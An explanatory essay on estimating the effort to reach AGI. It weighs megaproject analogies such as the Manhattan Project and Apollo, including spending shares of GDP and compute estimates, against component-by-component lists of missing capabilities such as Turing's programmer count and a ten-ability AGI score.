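# Estimating the effort needed to reach AGI: megaproject analogies and component-by-component estimates

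## What "effort to reach AGI" means, and two ways to estimate it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Governments, companies and researchers who plan for it have tried to estimate the effort needed to reach it in two ways. Some compare AGI with very large past projects, such as the Panama Canal, the Manhattan Project (which built the first atomic bombs) and the Apollo programme (which landed people on the Moon). Others list what AI systems still cannot do and estimate the cost or time needed to achieve each item. The answers often disagree, partly because the two methods rely on different evidence and partly because people use "effort" to mean several things.

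### What counts as effort

Effort here means the money, calendar time, skilled labour and computing power needed to reach AGI. Labour is measured in person-years (one person working for one year) and computing power in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). "Training compute" is the number of FLOP used to train a model. An estimate of one input does not determine the others. Someone who expects AGI to cost a trillion dollars may expect it in five years, which means spending an average of $200 billion a year, or in fifty, which means $20 billion a year.

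Much of the disagreement is about how well one input can be exchanged for another. Money buys computing power fairly directly, as long as factories can make enough chips and power stations can run them. It buys skilled labour less well, because few people have the skills, and higher pay moves them between employers before it leads to new people being trained. It is less clear whether money can buy time. Ten painters can paint ten rooms in the time one painter needs for one room, but they cannot make the first coat dry faster. A bigger budget would bring AGI closer if the remaining work can mostly be divided up like the rooms, but it would change the date much less if the work is mostly a sequence in which each discovery has to come before anyone can see the next problem. Two people can therefore agree on how much AGI will cost and still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

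The answer also depends on what counts as reaching AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a fairly modest test, the "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, set the far more demanding goal of programs "with all the intellectual abilities of humans" in notes that survive in SAILDART (1972), an archive of files from his laboratory at Stanford.

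A program could meet Turing's standard by keeping up a conversation for five minutes but still be useless for a week's office work, and so fall far short of McCarthy's standard. Most current definitions lie between these two, and some divide general intelligence into parts; one lists ten abilities. A forecast of cost or date means little unless we know which definition it uses.

### Neighbours' bills and lists of jobs

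Suppose a family wants to know what it will cost to renovate their house. They can ask the five neighbours who have renovated similar houses, who paid between $60,000 and $140,000, with a median of $85,000. Or they can walk through the house and estimate the cost of each job: $12,000 for wiring, $18,000 for the bathroom, $25,000 for the kitchen, and $9,000 for plaster and paint, which adds up to $64,000.

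Asking the neighbours is an example of the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases turned out. Their houses are the reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the base rate (here, the typical bill and the spread around it). Walking through with a notebook is the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case itself.

The two answers can differ by $21,000 even if the arithmetic in both is right. The neighbours' bills include the cost of surprises, such as the rotten joists that one of them found under the bathroom floor and had to replace. The notebook doesn't include rotten joists, because nobody has lifted the family's floor yet. But if the family lives in a converted windmill, the bills from a row of ordinary houses are a poor guide, and the notebook may be the best they have. The notebook is also more useful once work begins. The family can use it to see that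 the wiring has to come before the plaster, to cross off what is finished, and to estimate again.

How they combine the estimates also depends on which input they are estimating. They can add up the dollars but can't simply add up the weeks, because the electrician and the kitchen supplier may work at the same time, while the plasterer has to wait for the electrician. To get a completion date from a list of jobs, one also needs to know their order and how many can be done at the same time.

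The outside view of AGI is usually a megaproject analogy, which bases an estimate for AGI on the cost, duration or outcome of megaprojects. A megaproject is a very large undertaking with one stated goal that takes years and costs billions of dollars in today's money. The inside view is a component-by-component estimate, in which the forecaster lists what is missing, judges the cost or time of each item, and combines the results.

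Each item on that list is a gap, meaning a missing capability together with a test that would show when a program has it. The test makes the item usable in an estimate. For example, "common sense" counts as a gap only once it has a test, because two people can watch the same program and disagree about whether it has any. The test could be whether the program answers a specified set of questions about everyday situations correctly as often as an adult does, though people could still disagree about whether the questions capture what they mean by common sense.

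### Turing's sixty programmers

Both methods are much older than the current spending on AI. In his 1950 paper, Turing made an inside-view estimate of how much programming the imitation game would need.

Turing first estimated the size of the finished program. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He inclined to the lower figures and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of the total. He wrote that he would be surprised if a program needed more than 10^9 digits to play the imitation game well. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he concluded, about sixty people working steadily through the fifty years he had allowed might do the job.

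One can redo the division. If each person works d days a year, the number of people is

N = 10^9 ÷ (1,000 × 50 × d)

Writing a billion digits at a thousand a day takes a million days of work. Turing's 60 workers, working "steadily" for 50 years, would each have to work about 333 days a year to finish. At 250 days a year, the job would take 80 workers. The total labour is therefore about 3,000 to 4,000 person-years.

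The estimate depends heavily on the number of digits assumed. At 10^10 digits, the lowest figure for the whole brain, the same division gives 600 people, and at 10^15 it gives 60 million. Turing chose 10^9 based on judgements about how much of the brain the game would use, which nobody could check in 1950.

Turing's estimate also assumed that nothing would go into the waste-paper basket, so it makes no allowance for wrong turns. It leaves out the time that sixty people would spend making their parts fit together, and it treats people and years as interchangeable. Turing fixed the time at fifty years and solved for the number of people. The same formula gives 3,000 people for a single year, but it doesn't show whether 3,000 people could write such a program in a year.

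Turing wanted a faster method than this plan, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that programming something like it would be easy, and he assumed as a first approximation that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also warned that nobody should expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. His figure of sixty people therefore covers only writing everything by hand, and he gave no total for the child-machine method. Any component-by-component estimate could likewise stop applying, because a new method can remove items from the list or add ones that nobody had thought of.

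Turing based his estimate on the amount of program needed and did not list capabilities. Five years later, McCarthy and three colleagues listed some when they asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, as reprinted by Dr. Dobb's, was for a "2 month, 10 man study", or 20 person-months of work. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They promised only a significant advance on one or more of these problems, not human-level AI, but Nilsson (2012), in *John McCarthy*, reports that McCarthy later said not much had come out of the workshop itself. The proposal gave no test for any of the four items and no estimate of the effort each would take, so the items are headings under which one might look for gaps.

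### McCarthy's fraction of a Manhattan Project

An early comparison with megaprojects appears in a quip credited to McCarthy. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* dates it to 1978 and has McCarthy asking for 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. In The New York Times' obituary *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011) and The Bend Bulletin's *McCarthy early theorist of AI coding, e-commerce* (2011), he asks for 1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources.

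Neither version gives an occasion or an original document. The year 1978 comes only from a BBVA OpenMind article, whose details call for some caution because it also calls the Great Depression the "Great Recession" when describing McCarthy's birth in 1927. McCarthy may well have told the joke more than once and changed the numbers. He reputedly made a remark of this kind, but its exact figures are uncertain.

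Those figures shouldn't be used as estimates, but the difference between them is informative. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion in the money of the time, so 0.3 of it is about $600 million and a tenth is about $200 million. The money differs by a factor of three, while the number of Einsteins hardly changes. In both versions, the joke depends on combining a project that a government can fund with discoveries that it can't buy or schedule. Albert Einstein, James Clerk Maxwell and Michael Faraday stand for those discoveries in physics.

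McCarthy's own papers are better evidence of what he thought, and they are consistent with the joke. In his 1972 notes he argued for continued support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so he had some reason to sound confident. Yet he wrote that nobody could say how far off human-level intelligence was, because researchers had not fully identified the main problems. He thought it would take at least one major stroke of genius, and possibly more. After that, the rest might take only a few years, or it might require many further discoveries in succession. His estimate ranged from five to five hundred years.

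SAILDART (1987) also contains his answers to an interviewer fourteen years later. He said that some of the conceptual problems were "not even formulated", gave the same range of 5 to 500 years, and added that a hundred years had passed between Mendel and the genetic code. This is also an outside view, but its reference class is scientific discovery, whereas the Manhattan Project belongs with large construction and engineering projects. The choice of reference class greatly affects the forecast. A crash programme to build something may finish in a few years, but getting from Mendel's peas to the genetic code took several generations of scientists, and none of them could have listed all the steps at the start.

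In the same interview, McCarthy gave more precise forecasts for smaller advances. He expected industrial robots that use vision and certain classification programs to become economically important in 5 to 10 years, and he doubted that household servant robots would arrive within 50. He gave narrow ranges when he could describe the remaining work, but enormous ones otherwise. This seems a sensible way to forecast, although it leaves anyone planning for human-level AI with a range too wide to use.

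It is less clear whether he had always been so cautious. According to The New York Times, the Stanford laboratory he founded in the 1960s aimed to create a working artificial intelligence within a decade, and he came to respect the difficulty only years later. But Nilsson describes him as always modest about progress, and convinced that many discoveries and inventions had to come before programs could reach general human levels of thinking. The notes show that he held the cautious view by the end of 1972. The ten-year target may not have been his private forecast, since such a target helps a new laboratory win Pentagon money.

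People who argue about the effort today take one of three positions. Some think past megaprojects are the best available guide to what AGI will take. Others think AGI is too unlike those projects, so the effort has to be estimated by listing the remaining gaps and estimating each one. A third group accepts the comparison with megaprojects, but only once researchers can list the remaining work. In 1972, McCarthy thought they could not yet do so. The three groups disagree about whether AGI belongs in a reference class with canals and Moon landings, whether anyone can write a nearly complete list of gaps, and how much sooner AGI would arrive with more money.

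## The case for measuring AGI against past megaprojects

People who compare AGI with past megaprojects accept that nobody can list all the work an invention will need before it exists. But history shows how much a rich country can spend, and how quickly it can get results, when its government wants something badly enough. They think a forecaster should start from that record and only then consider what is special about AGI.

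The atomic bomb is the favourite example because its funding grew so suddenly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tells the story in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series on AGI, Situational Awareness. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials set up a committee on uranium, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 towards his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, but in December the United States began a full-scale effort, which cost $2.2 billion. A 1940 forecast of a hundred times Fermi's grant would have been too low by a factor of more than 3,000.

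Comparing AGI to past megaprojects can support three claims of increasing strength. The most modest is that the projects' budgets show roughly the most a country would spend on AGI in a year. A bolder claim is that their schedules show how fast a crash effort could go, and the boldest is that their costs show what AGI will cost. Several authors argue for the first or second claim. Hardly anyone argues for the third in full, although the phrase "a Manhattan Project for AGI" can easily suggest it.

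### What the projects cost

The most useful single comparison comes from a Congressional Research Service report. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) gives the cost of the atomic bomb and the Moon landings in dollars and as a share of the economy. It does not cover the Panama Canal. The usual figure for the American work on the canal is about $375 million, which averages roughly 0.1% of national income a year over the decade of construction.

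| Project | Years | Cost at the time | Cost in 2008 dollars | Peak share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama Canal (American work) | 1904–1914 | about $375 million | under $10 billion | somewhat above the 0.1% average |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion | $22 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme | 1960–1973 | $19.4 billion | $98 billion | 0.4% |

American prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the Manhattan Project would cost about $33 billion today and Apollo about $145 billion.

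Sources disagree about Apollo's peak. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use the same 0.4% as Stine. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give about 0.8% in an analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The figures differ mainly because Stine counted only Apollo, while Berg and Ho counted all of NASA. In 1966, the peak year, NASA received $4.5 billion by Stine's figures, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo.

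Counting all of NASA's spending instead of only Apollo's explains just part of the gap between 0.4% and 0.8%. Scaling Apollo's 0.4% up to the whole agency gives 0.6%, and rounding can't account for the rest. Berg and Ho don't show their calculation, but they may have started from a larger figure for NASA's budget. The choice matters to anyone who uses the analogy, because 0.4% of the 2025 US economy is $122 billion a year and 0.8% is $244 billion.

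Apollo's total cost is uncertain too. Stine notes that NASA's website gave two totals, probably because analysts disagree about which activities belonged to the programme. Lightsource (2026) cites the Planetary Society's estimate of $25.8 billion at the time, or about $309 billion in today's money, which is more than twice Stine's total adjusted for ordinary inflation. Shares of GDP at least avoid having to choose a price index, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they describe only the most expensive year. NASA's average annual spending on Apollo was less than half its peak.

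### A ceiling on spending

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most influential use of these shares in her 2020 "biological anchors" report. She set out to predict when someone could train "transformative" AI, roughly AI that transforms the economy. She first estimated how much training compute such a system would need, using comparisons with brains and evolution, and then when a developer could afford it. For the second step, she had to assume the most anyone would ever spend on a single training run.

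Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* summarises Cotra's reasoning. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. She looked at leading companies' cash, market value and ability to borrow, and concluded that by 2040 one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project, including about $100 billion on computing for the final run. After that, spending would grow more slowly until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and then only as fast as that economy. She based the 1% cap on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

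Cotra's 1% is a generous reading of the history, because it covers only the computing for one training run, while the shares in the table cover everything the projects paid for in their peak year. At 2025 GDP, 1% would be about $305 billion.

The assumed path of spending strongly affects the forecast date. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, answered similar questions. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Their forecasts also implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's model. Hadshar found that using the superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model moved the median date from 2050 to around 2090, and that the slower growth in spending was the biggest reason.

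The low forecasts came from people who multiplied current costs by a modest factor. The higher ones came from people who started with company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards those levels. By 2023, developers had spent more than $35 million on a single training run. This is a decent reason to ask what large organisations could spend, not only what they spend now.

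Cotra's spending forecast has held up well so far. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged that she had come close on the growth of spending. Her dates now look too late mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. However, the growth so far is little evidence about whether spending would stop at her cap of 1% of US GDP, because no known training run has cost anything like that much.

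Aschenbrenner used the same two projects to make almost the opposite point. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he calculated that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, is now about $100 billion a year, and called this surprisingly small. He expected total AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3% of US GDP, so he also cited larger precedents. Between 1841 and 1850, private investment in British railways totaled about 40% of a year's GDP, an average of 4% a year, which is ten times the Manhattan Project's peak share. During the Second World War, the United States borrowed more than 60% of its GDP.

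These examples and the history of the bomb count against treating 0.4% or even 1% as a ceiling. According to Stine, congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check" for the project in February 1944. If so, the Manhattan Project probably peaked at 0.4% because it needed no more, and we don't know the most Congress would have paid. The peak shares show what a government has been willing to spend in a year, so they are better evidence for a floor than for a ceiling. Private companies have already gone past them. Lightsource expects the five largest cloud companies to have $775–800 billion in capital spending in 2026.

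### How fast a crash effort can go

Levin and Maas, who work on the politics of AI, were more interested in the schedule. They imagined a government sprinting towards AGI on a budget of about $80 billion a year, then 0.4% of US GDP. They suggested that the sprint might take 3.5 years, like the Manhattan Project, or at most 8, like Apollo. These durations match the dates Stine gives. Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942, and the project tested one in July 1945. Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969.

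The Manhattan Project was fast partly because it had enough money to try several methods at once. Nobody knew whether enriched uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, so the Army built plants for both, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. A poorer project might have tried one, failed, and started again with the other. An AGI project could also fund rival designs, if researchers had designs worth funding. Levin and Maas's estimate depends on a similar condition, which in 2020 they thought the field had probably not met.

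Most big scientific projects have been slower and far cheaper per year than the project to build the atomic bomb. The Human Genome Project took 13 years at about $400 million a year in today's money, and the LIGO observatory, which detects gravitational waves, took 19 years of development at less than $33 million a year. Levin and Maas attribute the difference to urgency. Governments did not fear losing a war if a rival detected gravitational waves first, but they may well come to think of AGI in those terms, which would make the bomb a better comparison than a particle collider.

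In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner confidently predicted that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He pointed to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when Congress went from inaction to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. Anthony (2020) asked forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus about the same possibility in *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* In October 2025, their combined estimate for the launch was 22 November 2027. On a related question, however, forecasters saw only an 11% chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project. Together, the two forecasts suggest that a national project will start soon, but that private companies will either reach AGI before it does or be left to do the work.

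Berg and Ho calculated what such a project could buy. They assumed that the US government starts it, pools the private sector's AI computing power, and spends 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year, on computing for three years. That percentage is the higher of the peak shares of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

To turn the money into training compute, they started from the H100, a Nvidia chip that developers use to train AI. It provides about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar of its price. They assumed that 80% of the budget goes on hardware and that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and achieves 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. A final factor of 2 comes from storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which lets the chips do twice as many operations.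 The whole calculation is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (244 × 10^9) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

This is nearly 6,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Without the switch to 8-bit numbers, the figure would be about 6 × 10^28 FLOP.

Berg and Ho also made a second estimate, based on Nvidia's sales. They estimated that the AI training hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, and that buyers would add an average of about $230 billion a year. Together, this hardware would match the computing power of 27 million H100s. A national project that took over all of it for 100 days could train a model with about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the training compute of Grok 3, which they took to be the largest model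 at the time.

The two routes give similar results partly because $244 billion a year is close to the $230 billion that American buyers would spend on hardware anyway. On these assumptions, the project would add little to total spending and would mostly pool chips that several companies would otherwise use separately. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the project four to five times the computing power of the largest single developer and bring forward progress in scale by about a year.

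They then checked whether so many chips could get enough electricity in one place. They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, while all of New York City uses an average of 5.7. Developers had newly planned 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put urgent orders ahead of others, a power similar to one the Manhattan Project had.

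But 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. Berg and Ho assume that a server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, plus 10% for cooling and other overheads. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts. They also assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would roughly halve the need to 19 gigawatts after two years. Getting close to 7.4 requires also multiplying by the 40% utilisation, but chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed draw much more than 40% of their power. If the real need is nearer 19 gigawatts, the planned gas plants would cover less than half of it, and electricity could delay the project more than a shortage of chips. Situational Awareness also treats power as probably the biggest constraint on supply.

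Berg and Ho give several other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. Demand on this scale could push up prices. Developers also need time for experiments and trial runs before a much larger training run, however much money they have. Berg and Ho suggest this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. They assume plenty of money and political support throughout, and they don't predict that such a project will happen.

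Even if a national project went to plan, it would save only about two years. Epoch AI had earlier examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. At that rate, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, so it would arrive around the end of 2029 without the project.

### A price for AGI

Berg and Ho estimated how much training compute a country could assemble, not how much AGI would need. The project they describe would have twenty times the necessary compute if AGI takes 10^28 FLOP, but would fall short by a factor of 500 if it takes 10^32. If AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, extra compute may help only by letting researchers run more experiments. Estimating the cost of AGI requires estimating what is still missing, and the budgets of past megaprojects contain no information about that.

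The closest thing to a cost estimate for AGI is an aside in Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner thinks it pretty likely that AGI will need a computing cluster costing about $100 billion or less, but says it might take a $1 trillion cluster if AGI proves harder than expected. The lower figure happens to match his estimate of 0.4% of GDP, but he gives it while extrapolating the size of training clusters and doesn't derive it from the Manhattan Project. It also covers only one cluster and excludes researchers' salaries and developers' spending on earlier models.

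One statistical argument for putting a price on AGI is that great technological goals have tended to cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in today's money, so AGI might too. But the costs of the two most popular examples differ by a factor of more than four, for reasons unrelated to AI. A third of Apollo's money, for instance, went on Saturn V rockets. We also know these totals only because the projects finished. McCarthy's joking estimate at least counted the scientific genius required separately from the money.

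### A Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme?

In Washington, people have used the comparison more as a call to action than as an estimate. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essays brought the idea to a wider public. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a project its top recommendation. The sentence asking Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI gives no budget or date.

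Berg and Ho report that the US Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's facilities, also repeatedly compared AI to the project in the months before July 2025 and indicated that it would use its powers to help AI succeed. These public statements expressed enthusiasm, but they don't show that anyone in the department had used the history of the bomb to estimate the effort needed to reach AGI.

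Some objections are more about whether to build AGI than how much effort it would take. The physicist and AI-safety campaigner Max Tegmark called the proposed contest a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), published in the legal magazine Lawfare, accepts the idea of a national project but argues that the United States should model it on Apollo instead.

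They point out that the Manhattan Project was secret and military, with a single intended use. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, so a country would gain more by using it widely than by inventing it first. Wide use depends on public trust, which they think a secret project would damage; they blame the slow adoption of nuclear power in America partly on its association with weapons. They also worry that a race to build data centres and power stations would favour China, which is very good at large construction projects. Apollo, by contrast, was public and civilian, trained thousands of students, and produced technology with many other uses.

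This is mainly an argument about how to organise a project, and its one estimate needs correcting. Chessen and Martell say that both historical programmes used about 0.4% of GDP "annually", or $100 billion a year today, but Stine's 0.4% applies only to the peak year. A programme with Apollo's spending pattern would cost much less than $100 billion in most years, so multiplying that figure by Apollo's fourteen years would greatly overstate the total.

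Their proposal also raises the question of whether AGI is comparable to the bomb and the Moon landing. Stine wrote her comparison because some policymakers wanted a similar push for energy research, and she thought the analogy had limited value. The bomb and Moon projects each had one clear goal, and the government was the only customer. Energy research had several, sometimes conflicting goals, and its results had to sell in private markets. The US government spent $118 billion on it over 35 years, in 2008 dollars, more than it spent on Apollo, but people have generally regarded the results as less successful.

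AGI resembles energy research in both respects. People disagree about what would count as reaching AGI, whereas everyone could agree on whether the atomic bomb had exploded. Chessen and Martell's programme has seven objectives, from education and health care to electricity supply and diplomacy. Private companies also build today's AI and sell it to the public, which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes as a departure from the history of nuclear weapons and space exploration.

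A reasonable reply is that rivalry with China could create the sense of threat that energy research lacked, and that a government that felt threatened might settle on one goal and become the main customer. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen. In Situational Awareness, he argues that national security will dominate the early years of superintelligence, as it did the early years of nuclear technology, and that most civilian uses will come later.

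## The case for listing the missing capabilities

People who prefer listing missing capabilities to megaproject analogies start from existing AI systems, because nobody can survey the route to AGI the way the Panama Canal's engineers could survey the land and work out how much to dig. Anyone can test today's systems, see what they get wrong, and ask how hard each failure would be to fix.

A list can also be updated as AI improves. The cost of the Manhattan Project is fixed, but a list gets shorter when a new model passes a test that earlier ones failed. A shared list also makes disagreements more specific. In autumn 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AGI was about a decade away. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) pointed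 out that such forecasts are hard to compare because people mean different things by AGI. Forecasters who use the same list can at least find the items on which their timelines differ.

To use this method, a forecaster defines what would count as AGI, tests current systems against that definition, judges how hard each remaining gap will be to close, and combines the judgements into a cost or a date. Most published work is on the definition and the tests.

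### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) carries out the first two steps in the most detail. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, so the definition has support from people who disagree about how close AGI is.

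Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking at which results tended to rise and fall together, a technique called factor analysis that they have used for over a century. The adapted list has ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". Hendrycks and colleagues define a system that scores 100% as AGI.

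| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others think | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Keeping track of information while using it | 2% | 4% |
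| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and retaining them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

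The points for each ability come from its parts. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2% each. Sample questions include whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread and what the net force is on an object moving at constant velocity. To earn points for long-term memory storage, a system must do things like recall the gist of a film, repeat a short text exactly after a delay, or keep following a user's preferences over time without reminders.

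The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed exam, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to score well by training on one set of questions, but two careful testers could give the same model different scores.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, mostly because it could handle images and sound and was much better at mathematics and reasoning. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage.

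A score of 57% doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, so speed, which includes moving a mouse pointer, counts as much as reasoning. The last few points could take more effort than all the others. Adding up the points can also hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would score 90%, but it could never learn anything new, so an office would struggle to employ it. Khoja and Hiscott themselves suggest that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. If we took that literally and used the lowest of the ten marks instead of the total, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would score zero.

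An AI that scored 100% could still lack abilities that some people expect from AGI. The score leaves out physical skills, such as moving a hand. It measures abilities that well-educated people commonly have, not the specialist knowledge of a good tax lawyer. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

### From a score to a date

Adam Khoja, one of the 33 co-authors, took the third and fourth steps in his article with Laura Hiscott of the magazine AI Frontiers. They sorted advances in AI into three grades. "Business-as-usual" engineering gradually improves systems with known methods. A "standard breakthrough" is about as big as the advance behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, which in 2024 began to work through problems at length before answering. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the whole field, as pretrained Transformers (the network design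 behind today's language models) did. For each ability on which GPT-5 lost many points, Khoja and Hiscott then asked which grade of advance it would need.

They concluded that ordinary engineering would probably be enough to close every gap except long-term memory storage. Their evidence is much better for some gaps than for others.

The case for listing the missing capabilities is strongest where there are scores for two models on the same test. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. OpenAI thus closed about 60% of the gap between its model and people in fifteen months. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the scores rose from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below the human average. These gains didn't require a new kind of AI, unless reasoning models count as one.

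Other companies had already done better than OpenAI on two other gaps. Sesame AI, a start-up, had better voice models than the largest developers, which suggests that the large companies had neglected sound and could catch up if they tried. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts taken without internet access. Anthropic's Claude models made things up far less often, though still more than people do.

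Some of the missing capabilities also overlap. AI systems do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns. When researchers described the patterns in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Much of what looked like weak reasoning was therefore poor visual perception, and better vision should raise scores for both vision and reasoning. Estimating the work needed for each separately would count some of it twice.

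The weakest grade is for understanding how physical objects behave. IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, measures whether a system can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible. The best models did only slightly better than chance. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, thinks more fundamental advances may be needed. Khoja and Hiscott reply that progress in one area tends to help in many others, so they wouldn't be surprised if ordinary engineering brought large improvements here too. They may be right, but they can't point to a rising trend or to a company that has already succeeded. If LeCun is right, this item needs at least a breakthrough.

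Khoja and Hiscott consider long-term memory storage, or continual learning, the most uncertain item. Developers stop changing a model's internal settings once they finish training it, so the model can't learn anything lasting from the people who use it. It can work from a long transcript of earlier conversations, but this becomes impractical over weeks or months. Khoja and Hiscott think a real solution may have to let the model make lasting changes to its own settings. They expect this to take a standard breakthrough and probably not a paradigm shift, partly because the largest developers were already working on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that many ideas close to existing ones might work. He has reason to be optimistic because he raises money for research, and he said only that the ideas might work.

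Khoja then estimated a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

No calculation connects these dates to the grades. Khoja and Hiscott don't estimate how long ordinary engineering will take for each gap, or how often standard breakthroughs happen, and their definition of a standard breakthrough rests on a single example. The dates are one well-informed person's judgement after looking at the list. By contrast, AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, estimated a time for every gap in its table.

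Khoja's forecast does, however, depend on long-term memory storage. A model with no points for that ability can't score more than 90%. To pass 95%, it needs more than half the points for it, even with full marks for the other nine abilities. So if continual learning does need a breakthrough, his forecast implies at least a 50% chance that someone makes it by the end of 2028, and a higher chance if anything else could hold the score back. People who doubt his dates can focus on whether that chance is realistic.

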